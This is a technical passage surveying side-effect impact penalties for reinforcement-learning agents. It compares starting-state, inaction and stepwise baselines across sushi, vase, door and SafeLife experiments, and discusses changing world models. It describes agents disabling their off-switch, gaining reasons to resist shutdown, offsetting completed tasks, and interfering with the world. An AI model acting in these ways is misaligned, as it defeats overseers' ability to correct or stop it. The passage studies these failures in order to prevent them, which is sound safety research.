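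$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(b_t; x) - \rho(s_t; x),\, 0\big).$$

By this measure, breaking a hundred vases is worse than breaking one. An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break the other ninety-nine without further penalty.

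Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty is

$$\sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

divided by a scaling term so that the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The stepwise baseline is built into this formula, since it compares each action with doing nothing in the same state. The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent which stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designer really wanted, even if the designer got the reward wrong at first.

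The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from escaping when somebody is about to switch it off. An agent that escapes can achieve more than it could have after shutdown, so a measure that counted only losses would not deter it.

### Sushi, vases and an open door

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has an errand elsewhere. With the starting-state baseline, the agent loses reward when the customer eats the sushi, because the world then differs from how it began. This gives the agent a reason to interfere by taking the dish off the belt. Both inaction baselines remove that reason, since the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

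Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this idea into a formal test. Take away the task reward, so that only the part of the reward concerned with side effects is left. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total the agent can then expect from policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the inaction policy. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy $\pi$ gives

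$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

A well-designed agent with no task should gain nothing by acting. Krakovna and colleagues apply this test to an agent that earns a bonus for staying able to do possible future tasks. In their smallest example, the world moves from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ unless the agent stops it, and cannot move back. Staying in $x_0$ keeps both states available. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent will hold the world in $x_0$ unless it considers a future task in $x_1$ at least 100 times as likely as one in $x_0$.

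Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive to preserve the sushi by imagining a second agent that starts from the initial inaction baseline. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the imaginary agent could also have done it. Preserving the sushi then earns no credit, because the imaginary agent would find it already eaten. They prove that this method works in deterministic environments.

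The initial inaction baseline causes a different problem when the task is to change what would otherwise happen. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, with a penalty of, say, 1 point per step. If the agent rescues the vase with 18 steps left and keeps it safe, it ends with 32 points, but if it then puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it ends with 47. The agent therefore scores higher by undoing the rescue after collecting the reward, a behavior called offsetting.

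The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once for rescuing the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the safe vase no longer counts as a deviation and the agent has no reason to put it back.

But the stepwise baseline can also miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tower. Just after the drop, the only difference from the baseline is small: the vase is in the air instead of in the agent's hand. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so the agent gets no penalty for the breakage.

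The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the current state, in which the vase breaks, with one from the baseline state, in which the agent is still holding it. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues instead replace the value $V(s)$ of each state by a weighted average over its whole rollout,

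$$(1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(I^k(s)\big).$$

If the vase takes two steps to fall and $\gamma$ is 0.99, this average reflects 98% of the damage at the moment of the drop.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the rollout makes a much larger difference. A person will switch the agent off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second. Disabling it at once therefore hardly changes what the agent can achieve, and the penalty is 1. If the same action is instead compared with being shut down, the penalty is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

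Rollouts are also flawed, because they assume that the agent never acts again. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent deciding whether to jump would then count a fall as an effect of jumping, since the rollout leaves out the landing. They suggest instead predicting what the agent would do under its current policy.

In another case, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, rollouts work as intended but the agent still behaves badly. The agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so closing the door on the way out does not reduce the penalty. If the deviation measure counts any change, closing the door adds to the penalty, because it saves a vase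 that would otherwise have broken. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent would still be at home and the vase would be intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

The same thing can happen with a self-driving car, which has to accelerate to get anywhere and then keeps rolling if it does nothing. If a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead, the car incurs the rollout penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the stepwise baseline includes the collision.

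Braking at the light, closing the door, and returning the rescued vase to the belt are all forms of offsetting, since the agent reverses an effect of its earlier action. But saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means of completing one. None of the baselines includes this distinction, so a designer who removes every reason to offset also removes the reason to close the door.

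| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase rescued from the belt | Vase dropped from a tower | Open front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | leaves the vase safe | pays when the vase breaks | closes it |
| Initial inaction | leaves the sushi alone | puts the vase back | pays when the vase breaks | closes it |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | leaves the sushi alone | leaves the vase safe | pays almost nothing | leaves it open |
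| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | leaves the sushi alone | leaves the vase safe | pays on dropping it | pays on opening it, then leaves it open |

### Experiments in small worlds

Researchers first tested these predictions in gridworlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small board. After Turner and colleagues published the stepwise baseline, Krakovna and colleagues revised their 2018 paper to compare all three baselines in combination with several deviation measures. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the behaviour they wanted as 1 and the unwanted behaviour they were testing for as 0.

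In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agents took the sushi off the belt, and came close to 1 with either inaction baseline. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline scored 0, because the agents put the vase back. Every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. The penalty could only do harm in these two worlds, so they tested which baselines avoided that harm. A third world tested whether the penalty helped. The agent could take a short path that pushed a box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that left the box movable. Agents with no penalty scored 0, while those with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

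Some results depended on the deviation measure as much as on the baseline. Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, because the agent could never get back to the starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices. Relative reachability without discounting did not cause offsetting, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

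Turner and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time and tested each version in five gridworlds. The full method, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, passed all five tests. With the initial inaction baseline, it failed only the test for offsetting. With the starting-state baseline, it failed the test for interference, and the agent disabled its off-switch. The agent also disabled the switch in versions that lacked rollouts or counted only losses.

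The two groups disagree about the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline did not disable it, and suggest this is because disabling it is irreversible. The two groups' implementations differed in several ways, so the baseline alone probably doesn't determine how an agent responds to shutdown.

Both studies tested the penalty under favorable conditions. The agents that needed to predict the effects of inaction had a perfect model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the scale $\lambda$ that gave the best score on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agents could not see. A designer would not have such a measure outside a test.

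In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues dropped the assumption of a perfect model. The agent estimated the effects of doing nothing from its own experience and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not yet tried it, so the baseline changed during training. Agents that earned the future-task bonus without a baseline took the sushi in every episode, and agents with the initial inaction baseline never did. When a neural network approximated the bonus, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05 interferences per episode. Adding the baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other worlds. Krakovna and colleagues' recommendation of the initial inaction baseline rests on argument rather than on these experiments, because it depends on cases like the open door, which none of the worlds contained.

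### SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have few states and one obvious mistake each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a larger test from Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Small disturbances there can spread a long way. The agent's task is to build patterns in marked places or remove red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward but break easily. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

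The researchers trained agents with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each cell that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. To score side effects, they compared the board with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Spawners act at random, so the researchers sampled 1,000 states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, and measured the distance between the two distributions. The table shows the results for removing red cells on levels with spawners.

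| Penalty $\lambda$ | Share of task done | Steps taken | Damage to green patterns | Change in yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Sampling noise alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent with no penalty barely affected the yellow cells. With a penalty of 0.5, it suppressed nearly all of them. New yellow cells count as deviations from the starting state, so the penalty favors destroying a spawner over letting it fill the board. This is the same interference as with the sushi, on a much larger scale. That penalty only slightly reduced damage to the green patterns, and a penalty large enough to prevent almost all of the damage also stopped the agent from doing its task. The trade-off was more reasonable on levels without spawners, where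 a penalty of 1.0 reduced green damage from 0.27 to 0.19 and the share of the task done from 0.76 to 0.70.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue that goal from each state. Compared with an agent with no penalty, their agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects on a building task with spawners. On an easier task without spawners, it caused 28% of the side effects. It caused about three quarters of the side effects on a third task and 63% on the fourth, where it also earned less reward.

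Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for deviating from the starting state. On two of the tasks without spawners, these agents caused fewer side effects than agents trained with attainable utility preservation, but earned less reward. On the task with spawners, they usually earned none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measure deviation differently. The researchers also tested most agents on the same levels used for training.

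Once the second network had finished learning, the researchers froze it and trained the agent against its fixed estimates for the remaining 3.9 million steps. The experiment therefore didn't test how the agent would learn if the estimates behind the penalty kept changing, as they could for an agent whose world model changes.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a harmless default for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that doing nothing can be disastrous in a task that needs continuous control. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with what would happen if the driver stopped driving at that moment. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

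Using inaction as the baseline can go wrong in two ways. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that the agent may decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option. The penalty can also become too weak. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Which problem occurs depends on the deviation measure. A measure that counts any change penalises the agent for avoiding the crash, while one that counts only losses does not penalise anything less destructive than crashing.

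Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reply that the baseline is meant to show what happens by default, and need not be safe or sensible. Its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. If a storm would have broken the vase anyway, the agent should not be penalized for it, however bad the outcome. This answer works well for storms but less well for the car, which crashes by default only because people handed the driving over to the agent. If nobody had switched the agent on, a human would have been driving.

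A designer can also replace inaction with a better default, such as staying in the lane. But someone has to write that default for each task, and impact penalties are attractive because they could avoid this work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses this kind of default with language-model agents. It compares the scores that several overseers give each proposed action with their scores for a designated cautious action in the same state, such as deferring to someone else.

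Inaction baselines also work badly where small causes have large effects. If moving a robot's arm changes next month's weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to do nothing or, with a small enough $\lambda$, to ignore the penalty. The problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve. Armstrong and Levinstein address this by comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. Nobody could have predicted that the breakfast would change the result, and any number of other small events could have done the same. The probability of Alice winning is therefore almost the same with the AI as without it, so the penalty is small.

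### Rewarding a task that stays done

If the initial inaction baseline is better for open doors and red lights, a designer might keep it and use the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. Instead of giving the agent 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt, the designer could give it 3 points for every step in which the vase is safe. The agent would still receive a 1-point penalty per step for the deviation, but putting the vase back would now lose it 3 points per step to avoid that penalty. It would still have a reason to close the front door, because it gets no reward for leaving the door open. This approach is sensible because designers usually find it easier to describe what a task should achieve than to list everything the agent should leave alone.

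Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other side effects to keep the task done. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. Finally, an agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to stop people from switching it off, a reason it did not have when it received all 50 points at once. This last objection is the most serious, because people rely on being able to switch an agent off when its reward turns out to be wrong. The designer can remove the agent's reason to resist by letting the points continue after shutdown, but only if the training process can still observe the vase and credit the agent.

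The designer can also restart the initial inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent has no reason to put it back. On the trip to the shop, the reward comes only on arrival, so the agent still has a reason to close the door when it leaves. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent earned a point for every metre towards the shop, the baseline would restart just outside the open door, and the agent would have no reason to close it. The penalty would also miss any harm still on its way at a restart, so the designer needs rollouts at those moments.

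Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent could reverse any of its effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. In the vase example, the intact vase follows from the rescue, so the agent must leave it alone. The open door does not follow from arriving at the shop, so the agent may close it. This rule allows the right reversals, but somebody has to supply or learn the graph, and it is unclear how to apply the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

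### The previous state, inaction or what people expected

Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna have discussed whether the natural baseline is the previous state, inaction, or what people expected the agent to do. Each has advantages in the cases above.

With the previous state as the baseline, $b_t = s_{t-1}$, the agent compares the world after each step with the world just before it. This handles the red light case well, because the pedestrian is alive before the step, so hitting her counts as a large change whatever the car would do by default. The agent also leaves the rescued vase intact. But this baseline brings back interference, because the agent is penalized when the customer eats the sushi. It also gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, since being switched off would remove nearly all the abilities it has now.

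The case for using inaction as the baseline is that it separates the agent's effects from other changes in the world. If someone dies while an agent sits unused in a warehouse, the agent didn't cause the death. A previous-state baseline doesn't separate them, because it attributes every change to the agent.

Turner and colleagues describe the choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have arranged things as they like them. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange things that way, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Shah and colleagues (2019) based a method on the first assumption. If a room contains intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them, and the agent can infer that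 it should do the same. Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to cause interference in a changing environment, because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

The third option is to compare the outcome with what people expected when they put the agent to work. Someone who lets an agent drive expects the car to stay on the road and stop at red lights, so a crash counts as a large impact even if it would also have happened had the agent done nothing. Someone who sends a robot to the shop expects it to close the door, someone who asks it to rescue a vase expects the vase to stay rescued, and nobody expects it to take a stranger's lunch. This baseline gives the desired answer in all these cases. It also fits the way people often talk about impact, since they would say that a plumber who mends a leak has done his job but that he has caused a problem if he fails to turn up.

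A baseline built on people's expectations requires knowledge that impact penalties were supposed to do without. To know that people expect a closed door, the agent needs a model of what they consider normal, and an agent with a good enough model might not need a separate penalty for side effects. Expectations can also be too low. If everyone knows that a robot breaks a vase on every trip, another broken vase is not a deviation. The owner, the manufacturer and a passer-by may each expect something different. And if the agent does its task far better than anyone expected, a measure that counts any deviation will penalise it for that too.

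This reference point also differs from the one in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, where people feel gains and losses relative to their own expectations. Here the expectations belong to the people around the agent, and they change as those people get used to it. A robot that behaves exactly as it did last year can have a smaller measured impact this year because its owners have learned to keep their vases out of its way.

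## When the model's predictions change

When an agent's world model improves, someone has to decide what to do with the baselines from the old model. The decision is simplest in a re-estimation, which requires no translation between categories. Even then, several reasonable rules lead to different judgments of the same conduct.

In the reservoir example, the old model predicts a level of 100 without the agent, the revised model predicts 60, and the actual level is 80. A designer could freeze the baseline at 100 or recompute it as 60. If the revised model is right with probability 0.7, the designer could instead weight the two predictions by probability, which gives $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 100 = 72$. The last option is to keep whichever baseline is hardest to meet. The final column of the table shows what happens if the dam leaks and the agent leaves the reservoir alone, so that the level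 falls to 60.

| Rule | Baseline | Verdict on a level of 80 | Shortfall after doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | loss of 20 | 40 |
| Recompute | 60 | gain of 20 | 0 |
| Average | 72 | gain of 8 | 12 |
| Keep the most demanding | 100 | loss of 20 | 40 |

With a frozen forecast, the agent trains against a fixed target, and an auditor can check its conduct against a figure that everyone knew in advance. But the forecast no longer separates the agent's effects from other changes in the world. An agent that does nothing loses reward because of a leak it didn't cause, so it has a reason to interfere, much as an agent with the starting-state baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

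Recomputing the baseline avoids that problem but reverses earlier judgments. An agent that lost reward yesterday for wasting 20 units would earn credit today for saving 20. The new baseline also reflects every revision to the model's predictions, including mistaken revisions and any that the agent caused.

Using the most demanding baseline protects against a revision that wrongly lowers the standard, but the standard can then only rise. Suppose the true figure is 60 and each new version of the model predicts it with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. The highest of 10 predictions is about 67.7 on average, and the highest of 100 is about 72.5. The standard keeps rising as versions are added, even though nobody has learned anything about the dam. A designer can limit the rise by counting only the last few versions.

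### Averaging baselines or averaging penalties

The designer can average the baselines and then measure the deviation once, or measure the deviation under each model and then average the results. If only shortfalls are penalized, the first method gives a penalty of 0 for a level of 80, because 80 is above the averaged baseline of 72. With the second method, the shortfall is 20 under the old model and 0 under the revised one, so the average penalty is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 0 = 6$.

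The two methods agree for the plain difference, which is a gain of 8 either way. They disagree when the deviation measure $d$ bends upwards, as it does if it counts only losses or counts any change. Mathematicians call such a measure convex, and for a convex measure Jensen's inequality gives

$$d\big(x, E[b]\big) \le E\big[d(x,b)\big],$$

where $x$ is the outcome, $b$ is the uncertain baseline and $E$ is the average over models. If any change counts, the two sides are 8 and 20.

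The averaged penalty is usually the better choice for a designer who wants to limit expected damage. There is a 30% chance that the action wasted 20 units, so a penalty of 6 equals the expected waste. The averaged baseline obscures this risk by using a single level of 72, which neither model predicts.

Averaging the baselines also discourages the agent from learning. Suppose an inspection would show whether the dam leaks. Before the inspection, the penalty for a level of 80 is 0. Afterwards, it will be 20 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so inspecting the dam raises the expected penalty from 0 to 6. If the agent averages the penalties instead of the baselines, the expected penalty is 6 with or without an inspection.

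An idle agent should receive no penalty under any of these models, because its outcome is the baseline. With the averaged baseline, it receives a penalty of 12 if the dam leaks. Averaging the penalties instead avoids this, provided that each model predicts both the outcome and the baseline. For an idle agent, both are 100 under the old model and 60 under the revised model, so the penalty is zero under each.

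### One model version for both sides

The same requirement applies to a single model that changes over time. Many impact penalties compare the values of states rather than physical levels, and the estimates of those values change throughout training. Let $V_1$ be the value estimate before a revision and $V_2$ the estimate after it. Suppose the revision raises every estimate by 10, perhaps because the agent has become more competent everywhere. If the designer recomputes the value of the outcome but keeps the old value of the baseline, an idle agent, whose state $s$ is also the baseline state, pays

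$$\big| V_2(s) - V_1(s) \big| = 10.$$

Over an episode of 100 steps, the idle agent loses 1,000 points for changing nothing. The penalty disappears if both values come from $V_2$ or both come from $V_1$. If the measure counts only losses, the increase of 10 hides any real loss of up to 10, while a revision that lowers every estimate by 10 makes the measure penalize the idle agent.

A method from ordinary reinforcement learning shows how a comparison can cancel shared errors. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on household and science tasks described in text. At each step the policy proposes four actions, and a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each. A critic, a network that estimates the chance of eventual success, then scores the predicted states. The value of the current state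 is the same for all four actions, so it cancels out, like the baseline in policy-gradient training, and errors in it don't affect the comparison. Attainable utility preservation has the same structure when the same version of each $Q_i$ scores both the chosen action and doing nothing.

Using the same version of the model isn't always enough, since the outcome may be a measurement while the baseline is a prediction. Suppose the model fails to predict rain that adds 5 units to the reservoir. If the designer uses the model to predict both branches, both predictions are too low by 5 and the difference between them is correct. If the designer takes the outcome from the gauge and only the baseline from the model, an idle agent appears to have changed the level by 5. But predicting both branches leaves out of the penalty any real damage that the model did not predict. A compromise is to work out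 the rainfall from the gauge afterwards and predict the inaction branch again with that rainfall included.

The two states also need to be in the same format. Gao and colleagues' agent completed 70.4% of the household tasks when it chose actions by the critic's score of the real next state. They then gave the critic the true observation but kept the list of available actions from the previous step, as in their predicted states. The success rate fell to 65.3%, although the events were the same. A penalty that compared a complete measured state with an incomplete predicted one could count some of this difference as impact.

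Armstrong and Levinstein add that the definition of a penalty can depend on how a program prepares the inputs to its probability estimates. If that preparation changes, the penalty can change even though its formula has not. A model version therefore has to include the code that prepares the model's inputs as well as the model's parameters.

### Stored penalties and scheduled refreshes

Many agents keep their past experience in a replay buffer and train on each stored step several times. A stored step usually includes the reward, and if that reward already contains an impact penalty, the penalty was calculated with whichever model version was in use at the time. Two records of the same harmless action might then have penalties of 0 and 10, and the agent would train on both as if the difference were real.

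The designer can avoid this by storing the task reward separately and recomputing the penalty whenever the agent trains on a step. This takes more computation. If inaction rollouts run for ten steps from both the outcome and the baseline, each use of a stored record requires twenty more predictions. The designer can reduce the computation by keeping one model version fixed between scheduled refreshes and recomputing all the stored penalties at each refresh.

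Engineers already use a similar schedule in Q-learning, where a network learns to predict total reward partly from its own predictions about the next state. If those predictions came from the current network, every update would also change the target it was being trained to match. Engineers therefore take them from an older copy, called a target network, which they either replace every few thousand updates or move gradually towards the current network. Gao and colleagues similarly compute part of the critic's training target before each update and hold it fixed while the critic learns, though on a shorter timescale. Engineers who train language models must also choose when to reset a reference policy.

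The analogy with target networks is limited because Q-learning uses the older copy for only one side of the comparison, and the gap between the copies closes as learning settles, whereas an impact penalty puts that gap directly into the reward. If every value estimate rises by 10 and a gradually updated baseline closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, an idle agent receives penalties of 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, which total 100. The older copy should therefore supply both the outcome's value and the baseline's, and the designer should replace both at once.

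Some old comparisons are worth keeping if each one is internally consistent. To test their critic, Gao and colleagues play out different actions from the same state and record whether the action the critic preferred led to a better result. They keep these records for four rounds of training, along with the two values the critic originally assigned, which come from the same version of the critic. Each round adds at most 192 comparisons, so discarding the older ones would leave much less evidence about the critic's reliability.

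### How estimation errors become penalties

A penalty based on absolute differences is positive even when an agent has no effect, because errors in the two estimates rarely match. Suppose the outcome and the baseline have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The variances add, so the difference $e_1 - e_2$ is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and therefore

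$$E|e_1 - e_2| = \sqrt{2}\,s \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s.$$

If $s$ is 5, every harmless action receives an average penalty of about 5.6 points, or half that if the measure counts only losses. Averaging over a hundred auxiliary goals doesn't reduce this penalty, because each goal contributes a positive amount and so they can't cancel out.

Doing nothing avoids this penalty, because the outcome and the baseline are then the same prediction and their difference is exactly zero. The noise therefore gives the agent a reason to do nothing, and with $\lambda = 1$ it will refuse any harmless action that earns less than 5.6 points. But the noise adds very little to the penalty for serious harm. If the true difference is 20, errors of the same size raise the average penalty by only about 0.01, because they almost never change the sign of the difference and so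 nearly cancel out.

The false penalty is smaller when the two estimates share errors. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, the penalty becomes $2s\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$, which is about $0.36\,s$ when $\rho$ is 0.9. Estimates from one version of a model are likely to share more error than estimates from different versions, because one version tends to make similar errors about similar states. This is another reason to use the same version for both estimates.

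The false penalty usually shrinks during training. If $s$ falls from 5 to 1, the penalty for a harmless action falls from 5.6 to 1.1, and the agent becomes bolder although its designer has changed nothing. A value of $\lambda$ that worked early in training may then be too low. The agent may also never reach this stage, because a large early penalty discourages it from acting and so from collecting the data that would improve its estimates.

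Small differences in value can be mostly noise. Gao and colleagues took 195 pairs of actions whose estimated chances of success differed and checked whether the critic ranked them correctly. It did so for 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The critic's two values typically differed by only 0.008 on a scale where certain success is 1. Accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. The estimated chances of success were also rough, because each came from only three trials. But when one action had succeeded in all three trials and the other in none, the critic ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly. An impact penalty that added up thousands of small differences from such a critic might mostly measure the critic's errors.

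Averaging $m$ independent estimates of the difference before taking the absolute value reduces the false penalty to $1.13\,s/\sqrt{m}$, so four estimates halve it. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the estimates share, for example because they come from the same incomplete data. It is still safer than ignoring all differences below some threshold, which would let the agent do harm in small steps. With the stepwise baseline and a threshold of 5, the agent could drain 4 units at a time and empty a reservoir of 100 units in 25 steps without penalty.

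Gao and colleagues deal with the problem by sorting comparisons into three groups according to the size of the gap. A group influences training only if following the critic's preference led to better results in recent real trials. An impact penalty could use the same test if the designer could sometimes observe what happens when the agent does nothing.

### Why better predictions can increase measured impact

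Better estimates reduce the noise penalty, but predicting the future more precisely can increase an agent's measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty $D$ is the largest gap between an outcome's probability with the agent and without it. An agent with limited foresight will find these two probabilities closer together. Armstrong and Levinstein welcome this in a footnote because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

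The advantage disappears as the agent's forecasts improve. Suppose an agent releases water from the reservoir every day at noon, which makes fog on a nearby road likely on half of all days and unlikely on the other half. A weak model cannot distinguish the two kinds of day, so it predicts fog with probability 0.5 whether or not the agent is running, and the measured impact is 0. A sharper model can distinguish them. When the release makes fog likely, it predicts fog with probability 0.95 with the agent and 0.05 without it, and on the other days it predicts the reverse. The measured impact is now 0.9 every day, even though the agent behaves as before and the road is foggy on half of all days with or without it.

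Using one model version for both sides doesn't prevent this increase, since both probabilities already came from the same model in each case. The increase is partly justified, because an agent with the sharper model can foresee which releases will cause fog, and people generally hold someone more responsible for harm they could foresee. But the penalty also rises on days when the release prevents fog, and for thousands of other effects that nobody cares about.

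Another penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein propose depends less on the agent's current model. The agent estimates what an ideal predictor, with unlimited computing power and full information about some later time, would conclude about the agent's influence. In the example, the agent with the weak model might know that an ideal predictor could foresee the fog, even though the agent can't. It would then put its expected impact at 0.9 from the start, and improving its own forecasts later would not change this. But Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an ideal predictor might detect any agent, however cautious, in which case the penalty would always be high. They suggest measuring how much of the later information such a predictor would need before it could tell whether the agent had been running. It would need more information to detect a careful agent, which leaves few traces.

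If a designer computes the penalty with a weaker model than the one the agent plans with, the agent could cause foreseeable harm without being penalized. It could predict that today's release will cause fog while the penalty is still based on the two outcomes being equally likely. Lindner and colleagues reject the simpler idea of limiting the agent's foresight altogether, since an agent has to predict side effects to avoid them. They think the deviation measure should distinguish ordinary changes in the weather from a hurricane.

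They also distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If the world is highly sensitive to typical actions, the penalty stops the agent from working at all. If it is sensitive only to atypical ones, a large penalty barely reduces the agent's usefulness.

### What the model knows about doing nothing

An agent learns most about the actions it takes, and a useful agent seldom does nothing. If it does nothing in 1% of its steps, only about 1% of its world model's training data covers inaction, so large errors about inaction barely affect the model's average accuracy. Rollouts of inaction have even less data behind them, because they predict the effects of many idle steps in a row. If idle steps occur independently, only one in 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps will both be idle, and a run of ten will practically never occur.

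*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes the general problem with a constructed example. An agent rarely takes a certain action, which leads to a region where every reward is negative. Because the agent hardly ever goes there, its model can wrongly predict a reward of 20 without much effect on the training error. A policy optimized inside the model then takes the agent straight to that region.

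When the rarely taken action is doing nothing, the error may last longer. An agent uses its inaction baseline only for comparison, so it can keep a false one indefinitely, whereas an agent that pursues an imaginary reward discovers that it isn't there. If the model wrongly predicts that the reservoir would drain to 20 without the agent, every level above 20 looks like an improvement and incurs no penalty for losses. If it wrongly predicts 100, the agent is penalized for a shortfall it did not cause.

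Delgrange and colleagues limit how much the policy can change in one update. The new probability of each action must be between $2 - C$ and $C$ times the old one, where $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2. They prove that if the model's errors are small on the current policy's data, the model remains reliable for policies within these limits. This guarantee doesn't cover an inaction baseline. For example, an agent that does nothing 1% of the time would have to multiply that probability by 100 to follow the inaction policy.

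A world model can predict badly under a policy other than the one it learned with. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn world models and use them to train their policies. The models' predictions looked consistent when the agents' own policies controlled the simulated game. When an outside policy that had learned to play in the real game took control, all five models made visible errors, including balls and paddles that vanished and a ball that reversed direction for no reason.

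They also trained new policies from scratch inside the finished models and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. Four of the original agents had scored between 17.7 and 20.8, but the new policies trained in their models scored between −21.0 and −9.6. The fifth agent had scored −5.5, and the new policy trained in its model scored −20.9. These figures come from one training run per agent, but four of the agents showed a similar gap in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

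Doing nothing for a long time is also a policy the model was not trained on. The comparison is imperfect, because a Pong player often keeps its paddle still, so the model may predict short pauses well. But it suggests that good predictions along the agent's usual path are only weak evidence of good predictions over long inaction rollouts.

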